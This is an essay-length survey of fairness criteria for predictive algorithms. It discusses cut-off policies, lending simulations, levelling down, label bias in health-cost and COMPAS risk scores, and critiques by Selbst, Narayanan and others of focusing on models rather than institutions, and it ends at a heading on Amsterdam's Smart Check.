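Suppose the college admits a weaker applicant and rejects a stronger one from the same group. Every member would prefer to swap them. Only policies with a cut-off in each group leave no such swaps, so with two groups the college has two cut-offs to choose. The number of places puts one condition on them, and requiring equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate adds a second. Together, these conditions determine both cut-offs. Error-rate parity also requires equal admission rates among applicants who would not graduate. Unless the cut-offs happen to meet this third condition, the college can meet it only by passing over stronger applicants for weaker ones in the same group.

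Under the theorem, for almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that meets the criterion is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning the college could adopt another policy that every member prefers. The exceptions are coincidences that a slight change in the population would remove. The theorem covers a version of error-rate parity based on whether applicants would graduate if admitted, along with two other causal criteria, and a corollary extends it to ordinary error-rate parity. It does not cover statistical parity or equal false positive rates alone. Each of these adds only one condition to the limit on places, so a pair of cut-offs can sometimes satisfy both the condition and the limit.

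Counterfactual fairness can be even more restrictive. Suppose that applicants with any given test score might have had any other score if their race had been different, and that the applicants with the best chance of admission have a 60% chance. Counterfactual fairness requires this to equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. Nobody's chance is above 60%, so the average can reach 60% only if everyone in the other group has exactly that chance. The same reasoning in the other direction gives everyone in the first group a 60% chance too, so the college has to hold a lottery. If race shifts everybody's score by the same amount, however, the college can satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting the two groups' cut-offs that far apart. The car insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example seems to be such a case, since their linear model gives race a fixed effect.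 Corbett-Davies and Goel expect such uniform effects to be rare in practice.

They also simulated a million applicants for a college with places for a quarter of them. For each of five causal criteria, some policy that broke the criterion would have admitted a more diverse and better prepared class than any policy that met it.

The theorem does not establish how much better the alternative is, and the gain could be tiny. The assumption about rankings is also more demanding than it looks. If one member cares mostly about grades and another about hardship, they may rank two applicants from the same group differently, and one will object to a swap that the other prefers. The theorem also covers only preferences about who gets in. Someone who objects to using race in the decision at all may prefer a blind policy even if it produces a worse class by everyone's standards. Corbett-Davies and Goel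 accept that people can hold such a view on principle, or because blind rules increase public trust in a system, but they think that most supporters of the formal criteria have not clearly made this case.

Meeting a criterion can make both groups worse off even when resources aren't scarce, as the diabetes example shows. Doctors who test everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans would bring both rates to 75%, but some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would miss a useful test and some white Americans at very low risk would have a pointless one. Using a model that ignores race does similar harm, because a predicted risk of 1.5% then corresponds to a real risk of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients.

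Their last example is a hospital programme that gives extra care to patients with complex needs. The data closely imitate the records of about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients. A model predicts who will have high medical costs, and the programme has room for 2% of patients.

| Rule for enrolling patients | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest predicted risk first | 758 | 205 |
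| Equal false negative rates | 747 | 113 |

Equalising false negative rates raised the threshold Black patients had to meet to enter the programme and lowered it for white patients, though a hospital might well choose this constraint to protect Black patients, since a false negative here means missing out on care. The threshold rose because a larger share of Black patients had high costs, and the unconstrained rule already missed a smaller share of those patients than of high-cost white patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had lower costs than white patients, and the same constraint increased the number of Black women in the programme.

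### What a loan does to the borrower

A place in a care programme is nearly always good for the person who gets it, but a loan may not be. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what lending policies do to borrowers' credit scores one step later. Someone with score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repaying raises the score by c₊ and defaulting lowers it by c₋, so the expected change is

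Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) − c₋(1 − ρ(x))

People who don't get a loan keep their score. The change in a group's average score is therefore

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan.

In their simulation, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank needs a higher chance of repayment, because it loses the money it lent if the borrower defaults but earns only interest if the borrower repays. If a default costs it four times what a repayment earns, it will lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above four fifths. In this model, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. But it turns away people whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and four fifths, even though a loan would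 raise their scores on average. A fairness criterion can help by getting loans to them.

Suppose that in a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. With these point values, a loan changes their expected scores by +52.5, +7.5 and −37.5. The bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

| Share of the group with a loan | Change in the group's average score |
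| --- | --- |
| 20% (maximum profit) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12.0 |
| 44% | +10.5 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 72% | 0 |
| 80% | −3.0 |

Statistical parity helps this group if it brings the lending rate to between 20% and 44%. Between 44% and 72%, the group still gains, but less than without the constraint, and above 72% its average score falls. The outcome depends largely on the other group. If that group is much bigger and the bank wants to lend to 80% of it, the common rate will be close to 80%.

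Equal opportunity can go wrong in the same way, and it can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. The reduction happens when members of that group differ so widely in how likely they are to repay that the bank lends to a smaller share of them than of the other group, but already reaches a larger share of those who would repay. Liu and colleagues found cases where statistical parity did harm and equal opportunity helped, and cases where the reverse was true. Equal opportunity is the more cautious of the two if the groups' scores are distributed identically except that one group's are shifted down, under some further conditions.

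The simulation used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, statistical parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity produced about the same change for that group as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, the bank lent more cautiously and neither criterion lowered the group's average.

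The scores and repayment rates came from real data, but the point gains and losses were assumptions. The simulation therefore shows that harm is possible, but not how often it happens. The average credit score is also a narrow measure of how people are doing. A loan that lowers someone's score might have paid for a course or a car that got them a job.

If someone can predict these later effects, the bank could aim at them directly. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's outcomes while costing the bank no more than a fixed amount of profit. If that amount were large enough, the bank would lend to 40% of the group in the table. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training algorithm that constrains long-term effects and keeps the probability of returning a model that violates the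 constraint below a limit set by the user. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes other methods, which estimate the delayed impact from what happens after the decisions and use the estimate as a reward when updating the model. All of these methods require a choice of which outcome to improve, and data or a model that links decisions to later outcomes. Statistical parity probably appeals to people partly because it requires neither.

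### Levelling down

An equality constraint specifies how far apart two groups' results can be, but not how good those results must be. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that developers often close the gap partly by making the better-off group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down.

Their example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses a larger share of future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients will develop the disease, and the model identifies 800 and 600 of them. The developer first relabels as high risk some Black patients whom the model had labelled low risk with little confidence. The model now identifies 700 of the Black patients who will develop cancer. More healthy people have unnecessary scans, but that is much less serious than missing a cancer.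 Going further would cause more false alarms than the hospital can accept, so a gap of 100 remains. The developer can still achieve equal opportunity by relabelling white patients as low risk until the model identifies only 700 of those who will develop cancer. This change misses another 100 cancers and doesn't help any Black patients.

Training software can do this automatically, though no sensible doctor would do it deliberately. The software typically looks for the most accurate model that meets the constraint. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least when the two outcomes were almost equally likely, and both groups contain such cases. Changing some in each group reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-off group all the way, which would mean overturning predictions that are more likely to be correct.

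Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this with the introductory example for Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit. They allowed more complex models and applied three constraints, and each time the software narrowed the gap by raising the rate for one group and lowering it for the other. An example from IBM's toolkit produced the same result. They also cite a study of image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods reduced the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. Developers can easily overlook such losses because they often report only the gap between groups.

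A fall in one group's rate doesn't prove levelling down. When a programme has a fixed number of places, one group may have to lose places for the other to gain them. The objection applies when one group's loss does nothing to help the other, and Mittelstadt and colleagues admit that the toolkit results alone don't show whether the losses were necessary.

Few philosophers would defend equality on these terms. A city could equalize access to public housing by abolishing it, but only a strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake and ignores welfare, would consider that an unqualified improvement. Mittelstadt and colleagues suspect that fairness researchers have adopted this position by accident, because gaps between groups are easier to measure than people's welfare. They propose minimum rates instead. The hospital could require the model to find at least 75% of future cancers in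 every group, without lowering the 80% rate for white patients. Someone would have to choose the minimum and accept the extra false alarms, but they would at least be weighing cancers found against additional scans.

### How much accuracy does equality cost?

The strongest practical defence of these constraints is that they can be met with very little loss of accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested them in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* on four problems where an organisation lacks the resources to help everyone who needs it. Three came from projects with governments, and the fourth used public data from a crowdfunding site for American schools.

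| Setting | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | A serious safety violation | Richer and poorer areas |
| Support for school pupils in El Salvador | Dropping out | Pupils who are old for their year, and others |
| Help for classroom fundraising projects | Failure to reach the funding goal | Poorer and better-off schools |

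Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome, and fairness by whether the model found the same share of true cases in each group. Without adjustment, the gaps between groups were large. In Kansas, for example, the models found a 50% larger share of the true cases among white people than among others. The researchers then gave each group its own threshold, chosen from earlier data, and tested the thresholds on later data. The gaps shrank greatly, and accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

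Scarcity may explain this. When a programme can help only a few hundred people, those just below the threshold are often nearly as likely to need help as those just above it, so swapping some of them barely changes how many people in need the programme reaches. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses in programmes with more places, and where the model is much less accurate for one group than for another. The results are also consistent with the theorem on dominated policies, because equal true positive rates are a single condition, which a separate threshold for each group can meet without passing over a stronger case for a weaker one in the same group.

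However, a small loss of accuracy does not show that a constraint helps the right people. The hospital programme with equal false negative rates was in effect a fifth such test. The constraint lost only 11 high-cost patients out of about 1,000 places, but it also took 92 places away from Black patients. In Kansas, the unadjusted models missed more of the non-white people at risk, so equalising the rates directed more help to them. A developer can tell which situation applies by checking each group's rates before adding the constraint.

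Constraints are easier to justify when the model underestimates one group. Liu and colleagues showed that a bank that scores a disadvantaged group too low will lend to fewer of its members than it would with accurate scores, whether it maximises profit or follows statistical parity. A rule that increases lending to the group can then increase it by more before doing harm. Suppose the bank in the earlier example believed that the 20 people with a 90% chance of repaying had only a 70% chance. It would lend to nobody in the group, and any constraint that led it to lend to those 20 people would raise the group's average score by 10.5 points. A calibration test would also reveal the mistake if the repayment records were accurate.

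## Can a criterion detect a badly chosen target?

A calibration test compares a model's scores with recorded outcomes, so it can reveal mistakes in the scores but not in the records. The other statistical criteria have the same limitation. Let Y be the recorded outcome, as before, and Y* the outcome people care about, such as a patient's need for care when the records contain only its cost. Every criterion that compares group rates uses the group, the score or prediction, and sometimes Y, but never Y*. Two hospitals with identical scores, groups and costs would therefore get identical results on every test, even if the sickest patients had high scores in one hospital and low scores in the other.

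Researchers call a systematic difference between Y and Y* label bias. Individual fairness could account for need through its similarity measure, and counterfactual fairness could do so through its causal model, but only if someone had already thought to include need.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people a year. Patients with scores in the top 3% are automatically considered, and doctors review anyone above the 55th percentile. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. Corbett-Davies and Goel's hospital example used an artificial copy of these data.

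The software uses a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the same score, however, Black patients were considerably sicker, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure. Earlier research had linked the difference in blood sugar alone to a 30% difference in mortality.

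| Criterion | With cost as the outcome | With health as the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blindness | Met, because race is not an input | The same |
| Statistical parity | Not met: the top 3% included Black patients about 1.6 times as often as white patients | The same, because the formula contains no outcome |
| Calibration by group | Nearly met: average costs of $5,147 (Black) and $4,995 (white) at the median score | Not met: 4.8 (Black) and 3.8 (white) chronic conditions at the 97th percentile |

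Obermeyer and colleagues did not report error rates, but in Corbett-Davies and Goel's example the false negative rate was lower for Black patients. An auditor with only the cost records would probably have concluded that if the software disadvantaged anyone, it was white patients.

Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to get time off work or travel to a clinic, and some Black patients distrust the health system or get worse treatment from it. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

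Calibration exposed the problem once the researchers replaced cost with health in the formula. So a criterion can detect a badly chosen target, but only if someone already suspects the target and has another outcome to compare it with.

The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably raise the share by less, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have. The researchers also trained three models that differed only in their target variable.

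| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share nearly doubles between the first and last of these targets, though any of them might seem reasonable if judged on accuracy alone. Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

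The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without any fairness constraint. When the study appeared, the manufacturer was still planning to include the improvement in a future version.

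Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the real gap could be even larger.

### How a company chooses a target

Choosing what to predict is part of problem formulation, which means turning a practical aim into a prediction task. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how one company did this. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American firm they call DataVector. Its subsidiary, "CarCorp", sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit. A manager at CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

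Staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. Quality therefore became the chance that a particular dealer could arrange a loan for that person, and the task became matching people with dealers.

That required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers had shared. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about 10% of leads. These scores came only as ranges, because US law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores without people's consent. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 made a loan much more likely, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. The model was barely better than chance for people with scores near 500, and the company eventually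 halted the project.

The two versions would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given most people a chance with some dealer, but also reproduced the dealers' preferences, including any prejudices. The 500 cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they had overlooked, but people below it might never have reached a dealer. Passi and Barocas don't say which is better, because that depends on whether widening access or reducing dealers' bias matters more. The team never openly debated the question. It changed the target because it lacked data, and none of its definitions depended on whether a loan would be good for the borrower.

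This single project never reached customers, so it can't show how often this happens. But it does show that a fairness test at the end might have revealed little. Error-rate parity would have compared how often the model misjudged credit scores across groups, which would have provided little evidence about whether credit scores were the right target.

A target can also be objectionable when it captures exactly what an institution wants. Passi and Barocas describe American universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Instead of giving one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, a university can offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students, who each pay the remaining $15,000. This brings in $60,000 a year, or $240,000 over four years. The policy would favour wealthier applicants even if the predictions were equally accurate for every group.

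### Crime and fairness as things to measure

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use terms from the social sciences to describe this kind of mismatch. A construct is an unobservable quality in Friedler and colleagues' construct space, such as need or teaching ability. An operationalisation is a way of inferring a construct from observable data, such as medical bills or pupils' test results.

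Even measuring height requires assumptions. If h is a person's true height and εₙ is the error in measurement n, then

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

With a good ruler, the errors average out over many measurements. Collecting more profiles from a dating website wouldn't average out the errors in the heights listed there, because both men and women exaggerate, and men do so more often and by larger amounts.

A measure should be reliable, which means that it gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. One New York teacher's effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year, which suggests that the score was unreliable. A measure should also be valid, which means that it measures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity, all matters of degree. The table applies them to COMPAS, where the construct is the risk of committing a crime and the operationalisation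 is a new arrest within two years.

| Kind of validity | Requirement | Arrests as a measure of crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | The results look plausible | Probably met |
| Content | The measure covers the construct and nothing else | Misses crimes that lead to no arrest, and counts false arrests |
| Convergent | It agrees with established measures of the same construct | Agreement with other scores based on arrests proves little |
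| Discriminant | It does not pick up other constructs | Arrests also depend on where police patrol |
| Predictive and hypothesis (sometimes merged) | It fits other facts and theories about the construct | Conflicts with surveys of drug offences |
| Consequential | Using it has acceptable effects | May reinforce unequal policing |

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys showing that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs. Yet the arrest rate for drug offences is more than twice as high among Black Americans. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests. Jacobs and Wallach argue that a score based on arrests "can only exacerbate racist policing practices", which seems too sweeping if arrests measure some crimes much better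 than others.

On this account, fairness is also a construct, and a fairness criterion is one way of operationalising it. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people have conflicting ideas of what it is. ProPublica and Northpointe were therefore measuring different things, and their disagreement was about values. Stating that disagreement in mathematical terms made it harder for defendants to take part.

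Parity criteria have poor content validity as measures of fairness because they leave out history and most ideas of justice. They also have a problem of consequential validity, since people may adopt a system labelled "fair" without examining it further.

The health software shows another problem with convergent validity. Three tests (blindness, calibration on cost and selection rates) all suggested that Black patients were at no disadvantage. But none of them used any information about illness, so their agreement was no more reassuring than agreement between two risk scores based on arrests.

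### Correcting the records

One reply is that statisticians can model the errors in a flawed target variable, which works best when the errors are random. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel proved that if the recorded outcome is the true outcome plus independent noise, giving the model more information improves its predictions of the true outcome, or at least does no harm. Systematic errors are harder to correct because correcting them requires assumptions about what the records leave out.

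Fogliato and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter for COMPAS. Suppose white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but more of them escaped arrest. For simplicity, suppose also that there were no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants were complete. About 294 of the 2,454 white defendants would then have reoffended without being arrested. If all 294 had low scores, the false positive rate for white defendants would be 349 ÷ (1,488 − 294), or 29%. If all had higher scores, it would be (349 − 294) ÷ (1,488 − 294), or 5%.

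| | Black defendants | White, as recorded | White, if the hidden reoffenders had low scores | White, if they had higher scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 29% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 60% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 59% | 94% |

Neither gap in error rates closes, even in these extreme cases. ProPublica's charge against COMPAS would therefore still have held if the two groups had offended at equal rates, since white defendants would still have had lower scores. Northpointe's defence is less secure, because predictive parity could fail badly. Calibration could also fail easily, since a standard test would reject it if there were just 20 hidden reoffenders, all white defendants with a score of 8.

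These calculations show how inaccurate the records would have to be to overturn a conclusion, but not how inaccurate they are. If 12% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the chance that a randomly chosen white reoffender has a higher score than a white non-reoffender could be anywhere from 51% to 84%. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a way to get more definite answers by building the probability of each error into the model, but someone still has to decide how the errors arise.

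Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest a different remedy, leaving some information out of the model. Imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because fewer crimes there lead to the same number of arrests. But the police are also more likely to arrest that person again. Adding neighbourhood to the model would therefore improve its predictions of arrest and worsen its predictions of crime.

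More generally, if the model is linear in a feature Z, it is better to drop Z when, among people with the same other features X, it is related to the true and recorded outcomes in opposite directions:

sign Cov(Y*, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y, Z | X)

The data show only the right-hand side, so the decision depends on an assumption about Y*. The artificial hospital data include a measure of health, which allowed a direct check. A model that predicted cost from patients' current health alone found more high-need patients, and selected more Black patients, than one that also used past costs and demographics. This held however many places the programme had.

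Finding a better target is more direct, when it is possible. It was possible for the health software because the hospital already had diagnoses and laboratory results. If the true outcome is expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a sample of people, which may be large enough to compare models even if it is too small to train one. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for health care, includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

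In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes a test for cases where nobody can observe the true outcome. The test checks whether a model predicts acceptable stand-ins for that outcome better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. A model trained to predict law students' first-year grades passed the test for gender but failed it for race. A version designed to conceal race also failed the test for race.

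Coston considers a failure inconclusive but treats it as a reason to reconsider the target and even whether the task suits prediction at all. The failure here may partly reflect the data, in which 93% of the students were white. Giving every student a 93% chance of being white produces an average log loss (a penalty for inaccurate probabilities) of only about 0.25, compared with 0.69 for giving every student a 50% chance of having grades above the median. Coston recalibrates the predictions for each outcome, but this does not seem to remove the difference. Passing the test would not rule out the health software's problem, because a model can predict illness much better than race and still underestimate illness in one group.

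### When there is no true label

All of these corrections assume that a true outcome exists, even if nobody has recorded it. This is reasonable for reoffending, since a person either commits another crime or does not. It is less clearly so for health, which Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge has no single precise measure, though a count of chronic conditions is surely closer to need than a medical bill is.

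A "good employee" is even harder to define. People roughly agree on which emails are spam, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out, but employers can reasonably want different things from their staff. In an example from *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), an employer who uses past salary to measure employee quality builds existing pay gaps between men and women into the target. A statistician could estimate how far salary departs from quality, but only after the employer had decided what quality meant.

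CarCorp had both kinds of problem. With enough records of dealers' decisions, its data scientists could have measured how often a credit score above 500 failed to predict who would get a loan, but they couldn't have determined from any records whether a good lead should be good for the dealer or for the borrower.

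## Is the algorithm the right place to look for the injustice?

CarCorp's definition of a good lead depended on what kind of business it wanted to run. Some critics think institutional choices like this one cause most of the injustice that people blame on algorithms. They argue that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts, employers and welfare offices, not of models, and that a researcher who tests only the model is studying the wrong thing.

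In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues made this argument from inside the field. Two of the five, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had already worked on the framework of construct and observed spaces. Computer scientists learn early to use abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Selbst and colleagues think this approach fails for fairness because a defendant's treatment depends on the whole "sociotechnical system", made up of the risk score, the judge who reads it and the court that employs the judge.

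### Five traps

They describe five traps. The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that is supposed to be fair. A developer may promise that the racial gap in detention will stay below some figure if courts use certain thresholds, but the promise no longer holds if judges ignore the recommendations. Narayanan cites Kentucky, where judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas after the state introduced risk scores. Black and white defendants in the same county gained about equally, but white defendants gained more across the state, which no test of the score alone could have predicted. Suppose, for example, that release rates rose by 20 percentage points in rural counties and 5 in cities, and that 60% of white defendants but only 10% of black defendants were in rural counties. The release rate would then rise by 14 points for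 white defendants and 6.5 for black defendants.

The portability trap is reusing a tool where its assumptions don't apply. Code that equalises false positive rates may suit a court, where a false positive can keep someone in jail. In a program that screens CVs, the same code would equalise the rate of the less important mistake, because a false positive leads to an unnecessary interview, while a false negative ends the applicant's chances.

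People who reduce fairness to a formula fall into the formalism trap. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, but might lawfully fire the same worker for another reason. The outcome is the same, so we can't distinguish the two cases by looking only at outcomes.

The ripple effect trap is forgetting that people respond to a new tool. COMPAS's questionnaire asks how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested. Defendants who guess that an honest answer will raise their score may lie, and a model that relies on honest answers will become less accurate. A county might also adopt a risk score to reduce its jail population, then elect a government that uses the score to keep more people in jail.

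Finally, the solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release defendants charged with nonviolent offences unless there was a special reason not to. Selbst and colleagues recommend checking for the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything at all.

Some of the traps damage fairness research more than others. A researcher can include judges in the model, at least roughly, and can state which court a tool was designed for. Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can model a whole society, and suggest including at least one social element, such as an institution, alongside the technical one. The formalism and solutionism traps are harder to escape through better technical work because they concern the purpose of that work.

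### COMPAS without a racial gap

Selbst and colleagues wrote that applying the word "fairness" to a technology apart from its social context was a category error. Narayanan took up this criticism in an essay in a 2026 collection. He had earlier helped write the field's textbook, and in the essay he calls that experience "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment".

In the essay, Narayanan asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial gap in the tool's errors. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Some legal scholars object that this fails to treat people as responsible agents, whatever their race. Defendants might also be unable to understand or challenge their scores, and neighbourhoods with many people in jail would still suffer for it. Narayanan claims only that the debate over racial gaps has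 drawn attention away from these objections, not that they are decisive.

The example extends Green and Hu's complaint that parity conditions miss anything equally bad for both groups. Comparing defendants with one another doesn't address the objections, because some concern what the state owes to every defendant and others concern the effects of the whole system on people who never appear before the judge.

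Narayanan thinks so many people concentrated on the comparison because each group had its own reason to. Computer scientists got a clean mathematical problem. Legal scholars got new puzzles under established law, and companies had a strong incentive to avoid liability. Journalists found that the public reacted more readily to discrimination than to the lack of a right to appeal. Civil rights groups could draw new attention to old inequalities, partly because bias is easier to count in one centralised system than in thousands of separate human decisions. Talking about fairness also seemed to avoid a political fight over redistribution, although Narayanan thinks it only postponed the fight, as Barocas had warned in 2017. Companies that sold the systems found fixing a statistical gap much less threatening than demands to reform whole institutions.

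This is an insider's interpretation, and Narayanan admits that he is generalizing broadly. It may explain the field's popularity without showing that the field was wrong. The COMPAS example has a similar limit. It shows that a system can be unjust without a racial gap, but such a gap can still be good grounds for complaint. Narayanan and his textbook coauthors regard error-rate parity as meaningful when people use it as a diagnostic rather than a constraint. That is close to Fleisher's view that the criteria are evidence. "Category error" is therefore a little stronger than the argument needs, since a gap in error rates can be evidence of injustice without itself being the injustice.

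### Tested for bias but not for validity

The essay's best example is hiring. Vendors of software that screens job applicants often advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its product works. Some of these products score applicants on a one-way video interview, or on a game in which they decide when to stop inflating a virtual balloon. Journalists who tested one video tool, Retorio, found that the same applicant scored much higher with a bookshelf edited into the background.

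A tool that does nothing can easily pass a bias audit. Suppose it recommends each applicant with probability q, chosen at random. Then for either group, and for good and bad workers alike,

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = q

A tool that recommends applicants at random meets statistical parity and error-rate parity exactly. It fails predictive parity when base rates differ, because the share of recommended applicants who turn out to be good equals each group's base rate, which would be 50% and 20% in the two-group example. If the base rates were equal, the tool would pass that test as well.

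Narayanan thinks such a tool would harm applicants, because they would have to perform for a machine and guess what it will score highly in order to earn a living. Employers mostly use these tools to hire for lower-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. A fairness criterion applied to one employer's applicants can't detect that difference. Employers may accept useless tools because ordinary interviews are not much better and software is cheaper. If so, making the software fair is "a bandage for a bandage", because the software itself covers up a broken hiring process.

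Some evidence suggests that at least some of these tools have predictive value. Researchers reported that scores from the vendor HireVue would rank a successful worker above an unsuccessful one between 68% and 81% of the time, depending on the industry, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) quote these figures in *Against Predictive Optimization*, but point out that HireVue trains its models on people whom employers have already hired, so the figures may not apply to everyone else. An independent test of validity would be more useful than another bias audit.

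### Objections to prediction itself

Wang and colleagues, including Barocas and Narayanan, use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then use that prediction to make a decision about them. An example is a college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades. The term doesn't cover admissions based on a fixed rule about test scores or on a model that imitates past admissions officers.

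They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight with especially serious consequences, including COMPAS and the health software that predicted costs. They made seven objections. Two are already familiar: the mismatch between the target and what people care about, and the conflict between fairness criteria. The other five would apply even if a system satisfied every parity measure.

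An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A hospital's model once predicted a lower risk of readmission for asthma patients because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. The prediction was accurate under the existing treatment, but a hospital that used it to give asthma patients less care would put them in danger. A decision can also change the outcome that was predicted. Setting high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely.

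The training data may come from a population unlike the one the tool is used on. The Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, was trained on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

Many outcomes are also hard to predict. One study found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a simple model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS did with 137. Wang and colleagues' other main example is a tool for detecting sepsis in hospitals, which was much less accurate in an outside study than its developer had reported. That failure is serious, but sepsis is a medical condition, so it is strange evidence for a claim about social outcomes.

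The last two objections concern the people being scored. A proper appeals process needs staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. People may also change their behaviour to improve their scores. A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients expected to live longest after a transplant. Because younger patients would score higher, someone with failing kidneys would have had less reason to look after their kidneys and delay the need for a transplant.

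Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them before use. The abstract of the 2024 journal version makes a milder claim, that these concerns cause predictive optimization to fail on its own terms. The milder claim is easier to defend, because the evidence for some pairings of objection and system is only partial or circumstantial, and the eight cases were not a random sample. More importantly, the alternatives have faults too. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased, so even a poor model might be an improvement. They also mention a simple scoring formula that officials can work out by hand, which can be about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks.

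### Amsterdam's Smart Check

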